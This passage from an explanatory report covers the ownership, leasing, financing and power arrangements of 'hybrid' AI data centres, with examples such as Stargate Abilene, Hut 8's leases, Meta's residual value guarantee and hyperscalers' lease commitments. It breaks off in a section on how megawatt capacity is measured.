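# Hybrid data centres for AI: leasing, power and the governance of computing capacity

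## What makes a data centre "hybrid"

A data centre is a building full of computers, together with the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. In an AI data centre, graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the work. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, which suits them both to training AI models and to running the trained models to answer users. The industry usually measures a site's size by its electric power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Stargate, a building programme of the AI company OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has seven American sites with a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey by the research group Epoch AI, compares this to New York City's peak demand. Epoch AI tracks such projects through satellite images and company announcements.

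The GPUs and servers in a data centre cost more than the building. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memorandum from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), puts the cost per megawatt at $8 million to $14 million for the shell and $21 million to $31 million with GPUs and servers included. The building should last for decades, while a GPU has a working life of around seven years, or three by some estimates. A firm may therefore be willing to own one but not the other, which explains much of the industry's structure.

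### The firms involved

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud or internet services on a very large scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. (Cloud customers pay to use computers remotely.) Colocation companies are landlords that rent out space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own computers. A powered shell is a building that the landlord delivers with a power supply and the tenant fits out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often in buildings they lease from others. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make the models.

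One firm can fill several of these roles. Google develops AI models and also rents out computers. Crusoe builds data centres for other companies and sells its own cloud computing. The French AI developer Mistral is building data centres in France and Sweden, and *WSS* (Shih, 2026), a market note from the analyst firm Structure Research, counts it loosely among the neoclouds.

### Four uses of one word

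In corporate computing, "hybrid" usually refers to a hybrid cloud, in which a company keeps some programs and data on its own servers and rents the rest of its computing from a cloud provider. The term describes how one customer divides its computing, not who owns any particular building.

In bitcoin mining, a hybrid site is one used for both mining and AI. Miners run warehouses of specialised computers to compete to add entries to bitcoin's public ledger, which earns them coins. Some have converted those warehouses to AI, some have built new AI buildings on the same land, and some run mining and AI side by side.

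A data centre can also be called hybrid when one firm holds the land, another the building and another the chips, while a fourth uses the computing capacity.

Energy regulators use "hybrid" in yet another sense. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy proposed federal rules for connecting very large electricity users, or "large loads", to the grid. It used the term "hybrid facilities" for loads that "share a point of interconnection with new or existing generation facilities" (quoted by the American Public Power Association), meaning that the data centre and a power plant connect to the grid at the same point. The proposal covers such sites only where the load is greater than 20 MW (Wright & Talisman, 2025). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the federal energy regulator has since told grid operators to fix their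 own rules, which is less than the administration wanted.

In this report, a hybrid data centre is a site where several firms divide ownership, operation and use, or where power comes from both the grid and on-site sources, or both. A site can meet one condition without the other. Related Digital is developing a Stargate campus at Saline Township, Michigan, where Oracle will own the hardware and OpenAI will use it. The local utility will supply all of the electricity, so the campus is hybrid only in its ownership. The same is true of the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which will run on its own gas-fired microgrid. In Wyoming, Crusoe planned a campus with what it called a "hybrid power strategy" of fuel cells, grid power and gas turbines, and Google has bought the site outright. If Google keeps the plan and runs the site for itself, only the power will be hybrid.

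The definition leaves out Bitcoin, but many of the landlords now leasing space for AI started as Bitcoin miners.

### Six layers

Training a model requires six things, and different firms can hold each of them. The first is land with a grid connection, which includes the lines, the substations and the utility's agreement to supply power. The second is on-site power, which comes from generators, batteries or solar panels on the site's own side of the electricity meter ("behind the meter"). The third is the building, including its cooling and internal wiring. The fourth is the chips, along with their servers and network cables. The fifth is operation, the daily work of keeping the computers running and allocating them to jobs. The sixth is use, which means deciding what the computers calculate.

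Four arrangements cover most of the market.

| Layer | Self-built | Powered shell | Neocloud | AI developer renting through a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord, or a separate land and power company |
| On-site power, if any | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Landlord | Site developer |
| Building | Hyperscaler | Landlord | Landlord | Site developer and its investors |
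| Chips | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| Operation | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Neocloud | Cloud company |
| Use | Hyperscaler | Tenant | Neocloud's customers | AI developer |

The table simplifies the market. A hyperscaler that builds for itself may still rent the finished computers to cloud customers, who then become the users. Operation is often shared, with the landlord's staff looking after the power and cooling and the tenant's staff looking after the computers. To the landlord, a neocloud is another tenant in a powered shell. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, has confirmed leases with both Amazon's cloud division and Fluidstack, according to Shih. Its buildings do much the same job for both. The difference is that a neocloud lets its own customers use the chips, and the landlord may never meet them.

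The Helios campus in Dickens County, Texas, is a large example of the neocloud arrangement. Galaxy Digital holds the buildings and leases them to CoreWeave in three phases, totalling 526 MW of critical IT load (the power that reaches the computers). In November 2026 Galaxy registered a further building there, costing $1.3 billion and due for completion in June 2028 (Voltgrid News, *Galaxy Digital Registers $1.3B, 349,594 sq ft Helios 5 Building in Texas*, 2026).

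AI developers have also begun to lease data centres directly rather than through a cloud company. OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease covers more power than all seven Stargate sites that Epoch AI surveyed in April 2026.

### Abilene, layer by layer

The first Stargate campus, at Abilene in west Texas, has a different firm at almost every level.

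Lancium, a Texan energy company, owns the land and leases it to Crusoe, according to *Lancium*, an entry in the data-centre directory Baxtel. BTW Media describes the same division of labour at Abilene and at a newer campus in Childress, Texas. Company statements are less clear about who owns the land but agree on who does what. When Crusoe (2024) announced the project, it listed land acquisition, the grid connection and the management of the site's power among Lancium's tasks, and said that Crusoe would "own and develop the data center". The 1.2 GW grid connection runs through the utility AEP Texas to ERCOT, the grid that serves most of the state. Lancium has itself borrowed $600 million to develop its campuses, beginning with this one, according to JSA, its public-relations firm.

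On-site power is harder to determine. Crusoe (2025) said in March of that year that Lancium's plan included solar panels and large batteries behind the meter, with natural gas turbines as back-up. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile based on permits and satellite images, found that Crusoe finished 360 MW of turbines in January 2026, thirteen months after work began. That is a large amount for back-up, given that Epoch AI put the whole site's capacity at 0.6 GW in April 2026. Epoch AI also reported that gas and grid power were supplying the site together.

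According to Cleanview, the turbines probably carried much of the load while the site waited for its full grid connection, and would fall back to standby afterwards. Training can tolerate interruptions better than a service that answers users, so a developer might accept gas turbines as its main supply for a while. This is an inference, but the dates fit, since Baxtel records that the larger of the campus's two substations went live only in March 2026. "Back-up" therefore describes the turbines' long-term purpose better than their use in the first months.

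Cleanview also suggests that most of the 29 turbines Crusoe ordered from GE Vernova could be meant for Abilene, because their combined output of nearly 1 GW would roughly match the campus's planned 1.2 GW. This is a weaker guess, since Crusoe had more than 10 GW of other projects in its pipeline at the time. It is also uncertain when Crusoe applied for the original permit. The profile gives January 2025, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts the filing five months before Stargate's public announcement, which came that same January.

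Crusoe is developing the eight buildings but no longer funds them alone. In May, Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment platform for data centres. The three companies jointly sponsor the construction of six of the eight buildings. Crusoe's chief executive said the project "would simply not be possible" without the other two. The 2024 statement that Crusoe would own the data centre therefore needs qualification.

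Oracle supplies the chips. It began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 processors in June 2025, and by September the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud (Crusoe, 2025). Crusoe's announcement does not specify who owns the hardware, but Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, based on the companies' 2025 statements. As described above, Crusoe runs the buildings and Oracle runs the cloud inside them.

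OpenAI uses the result as a customer of Oracle, which is reportedly Crusoe's direct customer, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. The cloud provider Oracle, the site developer Crusoe and Crusoe's investors stand between OpenAI and the company that owns the land.

Microsoft's part of the site has a simpler arrangement. OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 GW but chose to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the project (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's withdrawal prompted speculation that demand for AI computing was weakening. Shih read Microsoft's arrival as evidence of the opposite, though one replacement tenant shows only that there was still demand for power at Abilene. In March, Crusoe (2026) described a new campus with two buildings, each with 336 MW of critical IT load, beside a 900 MW behind-the-meter power plant and a battery system. Lancium bought the land in 2025,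 Crusoe is building on it, and Microsoft is leasing the capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, Microsoft will own the chips and is their likely user. This is close to a powered-shell lease, whereas on the neighbouring site OpenAI gets capacity in Crusoe's buildings only through Oracle. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's buildings to cost $25.5 billion with their chips, or about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, well above the range in the Cleary Gottlieb memorandum.

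Abilene therefore meets both parts of the definition of hybrid. But it would count as a "hybrid facility" only in the physical sense, because the Texas grid is mostly outside the federal regulator's authority.

### Why firms split the layers

Oracle, a large company with its own engineers, could have built at Abilene itself. Its executive Mahesh Thiagarajan explained why it did not in Crusoe's September 2025 announcement: "Oracle needs partners that can operate at speed and scale". This is praise in a supplier's press release, but the economics support it. EY's *Hyperscale meets hyperlocal* (2026), a study of data centres as investments, finds that rent is a modest part of a hyperscaler's costs. One American operator told EY that a two-year delay in revenue matters more to such a tenant than a rent increase. Operators have an interest in believing this because they collect the rent, but the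 reasoning holds for any tenant whose chips earn far more than the building costs.

Whether splitting the layers saves time is less clear. Crusoe was fast to get power to its first two Abilene buildings, doing so within a year of starting construction in June 2024, but the other six have been delayed. In 2025 Crusoe expected to finish them in mid-2026, and by March 2026 it had pushed that back to the end of the year. Cleanview judges that OpenAI's Stargate sites as a whole are taking longer and costing more than its competitors' data centres.

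Capital is another motive. Hyperscalers can pay for a building through a joint venture or a project company that borrows in its own name. Kohli and colleagues explain that this keeps the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet and does not harm the measures on which its credit rating depends. The lease and its guarantees determine how much of the risk leaves with the debt. Splitting also lets sponsors find suitable lenders for each layer. Some now raise money for the power plant from investors in energy projects and for the building from investors in commercial property. A landlord that supplies only a powered shell leaves the risk of outdated chips mostly with its tenant, but it still bears some of that risk because newer chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can provide, and the tenant may prefer to move.

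A new grid connection can take years, so a firm that already has one holds an asset that others cannot quickly buy. Bitcoin miners entered the AI business because they had this advantage. They had large supplies of power under contract in places where electricity was cheap, along with land and industrial cooling. Morgan Stanley estimated that miners had about 6.3 GW of large sites in operation and another 2.5 GW under construction, according to a 2026 trade article republished by CARNM, a New Mexico association of commercial estate agents. The investment manager CoinShares reported that by October 2025 miners had announced about $65 billion of contracts with AI firms and data-centre operators. It estimated that AI returned about three times as much per megawatt as bitcoin. At the six listed miners that had announced AI projects, it expected mining to fall from about 85% of revenue in 2025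 to under 20% by the end of 2026.

Converting a mine into an AI data centre requires new computers, denser power, heavier cooling and several levels of back-up that miners could do without. This can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. One miner, Bitfarms, signed a $128 million agreement to convert a site of only 18 MW in Washington state. Leases have grown a great deal since. Shih (2026), writing in *WSS* in August, listed 352 MW of new leasing by Hut 8 at one Texas campus and a 191 MW deal between Riot Platforms and an AI developer that press reports identified as Anthropic. He also noted "growing pains" among the former miners.

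The Abilene campus has some connection to bitcoin mining, although it is not a converted bitcoin mine. Crusoe began by generating electricity from natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have wasted and using it to run computers at the well, with bitcoin mining as an early use. Data Center Map's directory entry *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* still lists bitcoin mining among the uses for which Lancium designed the campus.

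Some companies still build their own data centres, and the drawbacks of being a tenant may explain why. Kohli and colleagues report a view in the market that developers with available power now have more bargaining strength than the hyperscalers who rent from them. EY puts the direct cost of moving out of a facility of about 40 MW at $20 million to $40 million, not counting any disruption to customers, and tells investors to expect rents to keep rising. EY is referring to ordinary cloud computing, which must stay near its users. A company that only trains models has more locations to choose from, but it still needs one with power.

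A tenant is also exposed to its landlord's delays. In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a notice of force majeure because of delays over energy (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Force majeure is the legal term for events beyond a party's control that excuse it from an obligation.

Google has used both arrangements with the same developer, Crusoe. In Wyoming, Crusoe chose the site, obtained the government approvals and worked out the power supply. In November 2026 it announced that Google had bought the site before construction began. In Armstrong County, Texas, Crusoe is staying on to develop a campus for Google.

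## How a hyperscale lease divides cost and risk

Under a hyperscale lease, a tenant rents a whole data centre, or large halls within one, usually before the building exists. The tenant wants to secure scarce capacity, and the landlord wants a promise of rent it can show lenders. Because both commit so early, they have to agree in advance on who pays if the building is late, the cooling fails, or the tenant leaves or runs out of money.

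### Signing and delivery

The lease at Hut 8's Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, Texas, is a useful example because the company has published most of the commercial terms. Hut 8 first secured the site to supply power to an affiliated bitcoin miner and switched to AI as demand grew. In May, Hut 8 (2026) announced a 15-year lease of 352 MW of IT load to an unnamed "high-investment-grade company", one that credit-rating agencies consider very likely to pay its debts. Hut 8 expects power to reach the campus in early 2027 and the first data hall to be ready in the third quarter of that year, more than a year after signing.

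Hut 8 intends to fund construction with project-level financing, borrowing through a project company. The lenders would rely mainly on the campus and its rent for repayment, so the lease has to be signed early. Morgan Stanley analysts describe the same pattern across the industry, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. Developers borrow against long leases and guarantees from hyperscalers, which lets them build before the hyperscalers have paid anything.

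The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* calls the 2027 delivery date aggressive. Even after the building is finished, a new hall has to pass acceptance tests before the tenant moves in. *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, advises landlords and tenants to write into the lease the criteria for each stage of testing, a timetable and a procedure for fixing faults. During a delay, the landlord pays interest on a building that earns no rent, and the tenant may already have ordered chips that lose value while they sit unused.

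### Rent per kilowatt

A common way to compare rents is by the monthly price per kilowatt of IT load. Hut 8 values the Beacon Point lease at $9.8 billion over 15 years, or about $653 million a year. Spread over 352 MW, that is $1.86 million per megawatt a year, or $155 per kilowatt a month.

This is an average, since the rent rises by 3% a year. If the tenant took all the capacity on the first day, it would pay about $125 per kilowatt a month in the first year and $189 in the fifteenth. Over the term, the rent would total about $28 million per megawatt. The Cleary Gottlieb memorandum put the cost of a shell at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt, so the rent would cover that cost at least twice, before interest.

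Charging by IT load also gives landlords a reason to fit more of it onto the same site. Hut 8 designed the first hall for 224 MW, then redesigned it for denser racks of Nvidia chips, which added 128 MW without using more land or grid capacity. At the average rent, the extra IT load is worth about $238 million a year.

Comparing leases is harder because companies count megawatts differently. In December, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with "a developer of frontier AI models". According to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026), the site has about 200 MW of utility capacity, which is grid power for the computers, cooling and other equipment. The rent is therefore about $167 per kilowatt of utility capacity a month. IT load counts only the power that reaches the computers. In July, Hut 8 (2026) reported that its other AI sites had 949 MW of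 contracted IT load supported by 1,330 MW of utility capacity, or 71%. At that ratio, the new site would have about 143 MW of IT load, and the rent would be about $234 per kilowatt of IT load a month.

| Lease | Base rent | Term | Stated capacity | Average monthly rent per kW of stated capacity | Average monthly rent per kW of IT load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8, River Bend (December 2025) | $7.0 billion | 15 years | 245 MW, IT load | $159 | $159 |
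| Hut 8, Beacon Point (May 2026) | $9.8 billion | 15 years | 352 MW, IT load | $155 | $155 |
| Giga Energy, Project Clay (November 2026) | $1.0 billion | 10 years | 60 MW, measure unclear | $139 | $139 to $195 |
| Hut 8, unnamed site (December 2026) | $7.2 billion | 18 years | About 200 MW, utility capacity | $167 | About $234 |

The December lease therefore appears to cost about 50% more than Beacon Point. Its longer term explains a little of the gap, because three more years of 3% rises push up the average rent. But most of the gap is there in the first year, when rents would be about $180 for the December lease and $125 for Beacon Point. The tenant may be paying more for speed, since the site already has a live grid connection and Hut 8 aims to finish the building in the second quarter of 2027, about six months after signing. The tenant may also be riskier, or Hut 8 may be supplying more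 of the equipment.

The relative cost of Project Clay, in Hunt County, Texas, depends heavily on what its reported capacity measures. Bacudo (2026), in *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*, reports that an unnamed AI cloud provider will rent the 60 MW site for ten years. If the 60 MW is IT load, Clay is the cheapest of the four. If it is utility capacity, and the 71% ratio holds there too, Clay costs about a quarter more than Beacon Point.

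### Triple-net terms

Beacon Point is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays taxes, insurance and running costs on top of rent. Hut 8, the landlord, expects $9.8 billion of net operating income over the base term, the same as the rent. Net operating income is revenue minus the property costs that the tenant does not reimburse, so Hut 8 expects those costs to be close to zero. It still has to pay interest and head-office costs, and the building will lose value as it ages.

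The tenant therefore bears most of the risk of higher operating costs. The landlord bears the risk that construction costs more than planned, that interest rates rise before it has borrowed, and that nobody wants the building when the lease ends.

A data-centre landlord with a triple-net lease provides substantial services throughout the term, as Orrick points out, whereas a warehouse landlord with an ordinary triple-net lease does little except collect rent. The data-centre lease sets standards for matters such as temperature and response times. If the landlord misses them, the tenant gets credits against its rent, and after repeated failures the tenant may be able to terminate all or part of the lease. The rent therefore depends partly on how well the landlord runs the building, which concerns lenders when the landlord is new to the business.

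Leases also restrict who can take either side's place. Orrick advises landlords to bar tenants from transferring the lease to another company, but says they should expect to allow some changes in the tenant's ownership. Landlords often need the tenant's consent to sell the building. Orrick also advises tenants to check whether any of the landlord's investors compete with them.

### Length, renewal and leaving

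Tenants would like the option to leave a long lease early, but the landlord's lenders would prefer that they not have it. *Hut 8 Lands $9.8 Billion, 15-Year Lease*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes Beacon Point as a take-or-pay lease with no termination for convenience. The tenant would owe rent whether or not it used the space, and could not end the lease just because its plans had changed. Hut 8's announcement mentions neither term, so the evidence for them is weak, but such terms would help Hut 8 borrow.

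The tenant has three options to extend the lease by five years. Hut 8 says using all three would bring the total value to $25.1 billion, and continuing the 3% annual rises for 30 years gives almost exactly that figure. The same calculation reproduces the $21.3 billion that Hut 8 gives for its December lease with both ten-year renewals. The renewal rents therefore seem to follow a fixed formula instead of returning to the market rate.

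The tenant decides whether to renew, though The Next Web treats this fixed pricing as attractive for Hut 8. The tenant can stay and pay less than a newcomer would if market rents have risen faster than 3% a year, and it can leave or bargain by threatening to leave if they have risen more slowly. The agreed rents could bring in at most $25.1 billion over 30 years, of which Hut 8 has been promised only $9.8 billion.

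American data-centre leases have traditionally lasted 10 to 15 years. The credit-rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), finds that AI is leading to shorter terms with options to renew. The chips typically wear out or become outdated after four to six years, and the tenant must then decide whether to pay for replacements. A hyperscaler would prefer not to commit to rent beyond that point.

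Not every tenant has followed this pattern. Hut 8's tenants have signed for 15 and 18 years, and Oracle's new leases generally run for 15 to 19. Under a short lease, the rent may not repay the landlord's construction costs. A guarantee can cover the shortfall, as at Meta's campus in Louisiana.

### Meta's residual value guarantee

Meta will rent the campus from a joint venture under leases that begin in 2029, on terms that Moody's quotes from Meta's filings. Meta has committed to four years, at a total of about $12.3 billion, and can renew for up to 20 years in all. It has also given a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it must make up any shortfall between the property's market value and an agreed threshold. The thresholds for the whole campus total about $28 billion at first and fall over time.

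The first four years of rent come to only 44% of that opening threshold, so a lender relying on the rent alone would depend heavily on Meta renewing the lease. With the guarantee, Meta either stays and keeps paying rent, or leaves and pays for most of the loss in value.

The cost of leaving after four years depends on what the campus would then be worth, which nobody knows, so the table uses two assumed values. It also leaves the threshold at $28 billion, although the threshold will have fallen by then, so the payments shown are somewhat too high.

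| Assumed value of the campus after four years | Guarantee payment | Four years' rent | Total cost to Meta | Payment as years of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $12.3 billion | $20.3 billion | 2.6 |
| $10 billion | $18 billion | $12.3 billion | $30.3 billion | 5.9 |

If the campus were worth more than the threshold, Meta could leave without paying anything beyond its rent. Each property has its own lease and threshold, so Meta could also give up some buildings and keep others.

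Meta would be most likely to leave if it needed much less computing power than it had expected. If other companies were in the same position, few would want an enormous data centre in Louisiana, and the value of the campus would be low. The option to leave is therefore likely to be expensive just when Meta most wants to use it. Leaving could still be cheaper than staying, because another 16 years at the initial rent of about $3.1 billion a year would cost $49 billion, without counting any rent increases or new chips.

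### Why the balance sheet may show neither

Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when the lease begins. Meta's balance sheet will therefore not include these leases until 2029, though the company describes them in the notes to its accounts. Even then, the balance sheet may include only the first four years of rent.

A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70%. Meta can fairly argue that it is not reasonably certain to renew, because the decision is years away and depends on whether it will want to buy another generation of chips for the same buildings.

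Companies normally record a financial guarantee at fair value from the start, but this rule does not apply to a residual value guarantee within a lease, such as Meta's. Under such a guarantee, the company records an expected payment only if it is "probable" that the lease will end and that the property will be worth less than the threshold. In its 2025 accounts, Meta says that payments are not probable and that it has recorded no liability.

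Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew. That is too low to count the renewal rent, and the 40% chance of leaving is too low for a payment under the guarantee to be probable. Meta would record neither, even though it must either renew and pay more rent or leave and risk a payment under the guarantee. Moody's considers this a reasonable reading of the rules, but it may add to its own measure of a company's debt when it thinks the reported liability is too low. It also wants companies to publish updated estimates of what their guarantees could cost.

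### Backstops for weaker tenants

A residual value guarantee protects the landlord only if the company that gives it can pay. Many of the firms that rent data centres for AI are young and lack a strong credit rating, so a landlord may ask for a backstop from a financially stronger company.

In September 2025, the neocloud Fluidstack leased a data centre in Colorado City, Texas, from Cipher, the former bitcoin miner. The lease was worth $3 billion over ten years, or $7 billion with two five-year extensions. *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Google promised to cover $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received 5.4% of Cipher's shares in return. The month before, Google had backed $1.8 billion of a $3.7 billion lease between Fluidstack and another miner, TeraWulf, in return for 8% of TeraWulf.

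In both cases Google's backstop covered a little under half of the base rent. Cipher's rent averages $300 million a year, so $1.4 billion would replace it for about four and a half years. The landlord gave Google shares in return for this protection, although the tenant's credit was what needed support. This makes sense if the backstop lets the landlord borrow more cheaply, or borrow at all. The shares also give Google a stake in a company that rents buildings to Amazon, the kind of connection that Orrick tells tenants to look for.

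Google also provides a backstop for the full 15-year base term at Hut 8's River Bend campus. In July, Hut 8 said that investment-grade companies rented or backed all of its contracted AI capacity. A lender would want to know how much of that capacity these companies rent, how much they back, and how much of the rent each backstop covers.

OpenAI's lease in Ohio, announced in August 2026, has a far larger backstop. The landlord, SB Energy, develops power projects and data centres. It will own and run the campus, on the site of a former uranium-processing plant, and OpenAI has signed for 20 years. Deutscher reports that SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The 10 GW in descriptions of the deal refers to this new energy infrastructure, so the computers will probably use less. The first 800 MW of computing capacity should open in 2028, and construction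 should continue until 2032.

Nvidia is providing a backstop for the first 4.25 GW of the data centre and may extend it to the rest. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant comes forward. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any loss in value, up to $105 billion. This combines a backstop with something close to a residual value guarantee, given by the tenant's supplier instead of the tenant.

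Nvidia has a clear reason to take the risk, because the campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips, according to the Wall Street Journal. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy, so it will part-own the landlord as well as guaranteeing the tenant and supplying the chips. But if demand for AI computing fell so far that OpenAI left and nobody replaced it, Nvidia would have to pay out when it was probably selling fewer chips everywhere.

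### The total of leases not yet begun

At the end of 2024, the five largest American hyperscalers had promised $231 billion in rent on leases that had not yet begun. Moody's calculates that the figure was $662 billion a year later, more than the companies' total debt as Moody's adjusts it. By August 2026 it had reached about $1.09 trillion, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July, which brought the known total to about $1.16 trillion.

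| Company | Rent promised on leases not yet begun (Reuters, August 2026) | Credit rating (Moody's, February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329 billion | Aaa, the highest |
| Meta | $279 billion, before the July leases | Aa3 |
| Oracle | $260 billion | Baa2, with a negative outlook |
| Amazon | $137 billion, not all for data centres | A1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | $85 billion | Aa2 |

Microsoft's figure rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion within one financial year, according to the financial news service 9fin. Amazon's figure is harder to compare because the company also leases warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles.

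These sums cannot be added directly to the companies' debts, because they are totals of future payments over many years, whereas a balance sheet records what future payments are worth today. Assuming, for illustration, equal payments over the next 15 years and a 5% annual discount rate, the $1.09 trillion would be worth about $750 billion now. The companies' balance sheets already carry about $285 billion for leases that have begun.

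Some published totals are larger, but they include more than rent. 9fin counts $2.7 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments across a wider group of companies that includes chipmakers and satellite operators. Morgan Stanley counts about $3 trillion for seven companies, of which $1.7 trillion is for purchases such as chips, memory and networking gear. The most recent estimate, published by the Bank of England in November 2026, puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. This covers existing debt as well as leases, purchases and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The rise from $1.09 trillion to $4 trillion therefore reflects a broader definition, not a quadrupling of lease commitments in the autumn.

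### Does leasing hide risk?

Critics argue that these leases let technology companies take on obligations much like debt without reporting them as debt. A hyperscaler that borrowed $28 billion to build a campus would show the loan on its balance sheet, but it may show much less if it instead rents the same campus for four years and guarantees its value.

The companies do disclose these commitments. Reuters compiled its totals from public filings and calls the commitments "not hidden". The rating agency S&P already includes Oracle's $260 billion in its forecast of the company's debt, and Moody's adds leases to its own measure of debt once they begin. The notes to Meta's accounts give the four-year commitment, the renewal options and the $28 billion threshold. Most of the tenants are also financially very strong. Four of the five have credit ratings in the top three categories, and if AI disappointed,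 they would still have large businesses in advertising, software or retail.

This answers the charge of concealment well, but the risk is still hard to measure. Meta's filings give the starting threshold but no schedule of how it falls, and they don't estimate what the campus would sell for. An investor can work through examples like the two above but has little basis for choosing between them. The published totals could be too low, because they leave out rent for renewal periods that a company is not reasonably certain to use. They could also be too high, because companies might renegotiate, as Axios notes.

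The claim that the tenants are strong is less convincing for Oracle, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the August total. Its credit rating is only two steps above speculative grade. In May 2026 its borrowings were about 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 5.7 times with existing leases included. Oracle has warned that its leases may not match its customers' contracts in length or price. At Abilene, for example, it rents from the site's developer and supplies computing capacity to OpenAI. If a customer like OpenAI left or could not pay, Oracle might still owe rent on the building.

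Neoclouds and AI developers are weaker still, which is why they need backstops. A backstop moves some of the risk of their failure to Google or Nvidia, whose shareholders may not know they are exposed to these companies. On balance, the criticism holds more for particular tenants and guarantees than for the industry's total. Microsoft could probably absorb a great deal of unwanted rent, but a much smaller sum could ruin a neocloud and hurt its landlord.

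### When a tenant fails

Meta's guarantee protects its landlord if Meta chooses to leave, but a landlord could not rely on a bankrupt tenant to honour its own guarantee. Only a backstop from another company would help in that case.

If Fluidstack stopped paying Cipher, Cipher would turn first to Google, whose promise is limited to $1.4 billion, and would meanwhile look for a new tenant. In a strong market this might be easy, and the new rent might be higher. When OpenAI decided not to expand at Abilene, Microsoft soon filled the gap, although OpenAI had not defaulted. In a weak market, Cipher might have to accept less rent or leave the building empty. At Beacon Point, for example, an empty month in the sixth year of the lease would cost Hut 8 about $51 million.

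The landlord's lenders would be next at risk. With project-level financing, they would normally have a claim on the building and its income, but only limited rights against the parent company. If the rent no longer covered the loan payments, they could agree to wait for payment, or take the building and sell it. If it sold for less than the debt, they would bear the loss.

The chips would usually be handled separately, because in a neocloud lease they belong to the tenant, who may have borrowed against them. The tenant's lenders could want to move or sell the chips. But a hall without chips earns nothing from computing, and chips in storage earn nothing and lose value quickly, so both sets of lenders would have a reason to look for a buyer who would keep the computers running where they are. Recent prices suggest such a buyer would be easy to find today. In late November 2026, EconoTimes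 reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, had risen about 41%, to $3.10 an hour.

The harder case is when many tenants are in trouble together. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warns that the financing of AI is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank's concerns include special-purpose companies that depend on hyperscalers' leases, backstops and guarantees. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

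OpenAI's Ohio lease shows what "circular" can mean. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, SB Energy could lose its tenant, and Nvidia could lose a customer, have to pay on its guarantee and see its stake in SB Energy lose value. Lending to all three companies would therefore protect a lender less than it seemed to.

The Bank describes a danger but does not forecast a crisis. Its $4 trillion is the amount hyperscalers might have to pay, mostly for buildings and equipment they want. The Bank also found that Britain's financial system had been resilient. AI shares fell sharply in November, and companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week, but the effect on other markets was limited. A fall in share prices does not by itself stop a tenant from paying its rent. However, lower-rated companies connected with AI, including the kinds of firms that most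 need a backstop, did have to pay more to borrow relative to safer ones.

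## What a megawatt of capacity means and what limits supply

Landlords, lenders, utilities and governments measure data centres in megawatts, but they often count different things. Hut 8's Beacon Point campus in Texas is rated at 1,000 MW in the landlord's utility agreement and 704 MW in its leases. As of December 2026, it has no grid power or working computers.

### Five measures of capacity

A developer starts by asking a utility or grid operator to study whether the grid can supply a site. The amount of power the developer asks for is the requested capacity. Nobody has promised anything at this stage, and the developer may have neither a tenant nor the money to build.

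A data centre's contracted capacity can mean the grid power agreed with a utility or the IT load leased to tenants. At Beacon Point, Hut 8 has an interconnection agreement with the utility, AEP Texas, for 1,000 MW, while its leases with the tenant are measured in IT load. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026) puts the grid power needed for the first lease's 352 MW at roughly 500 MW. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the same tenant leased another 352 MW for 15 years, which filled the campus.

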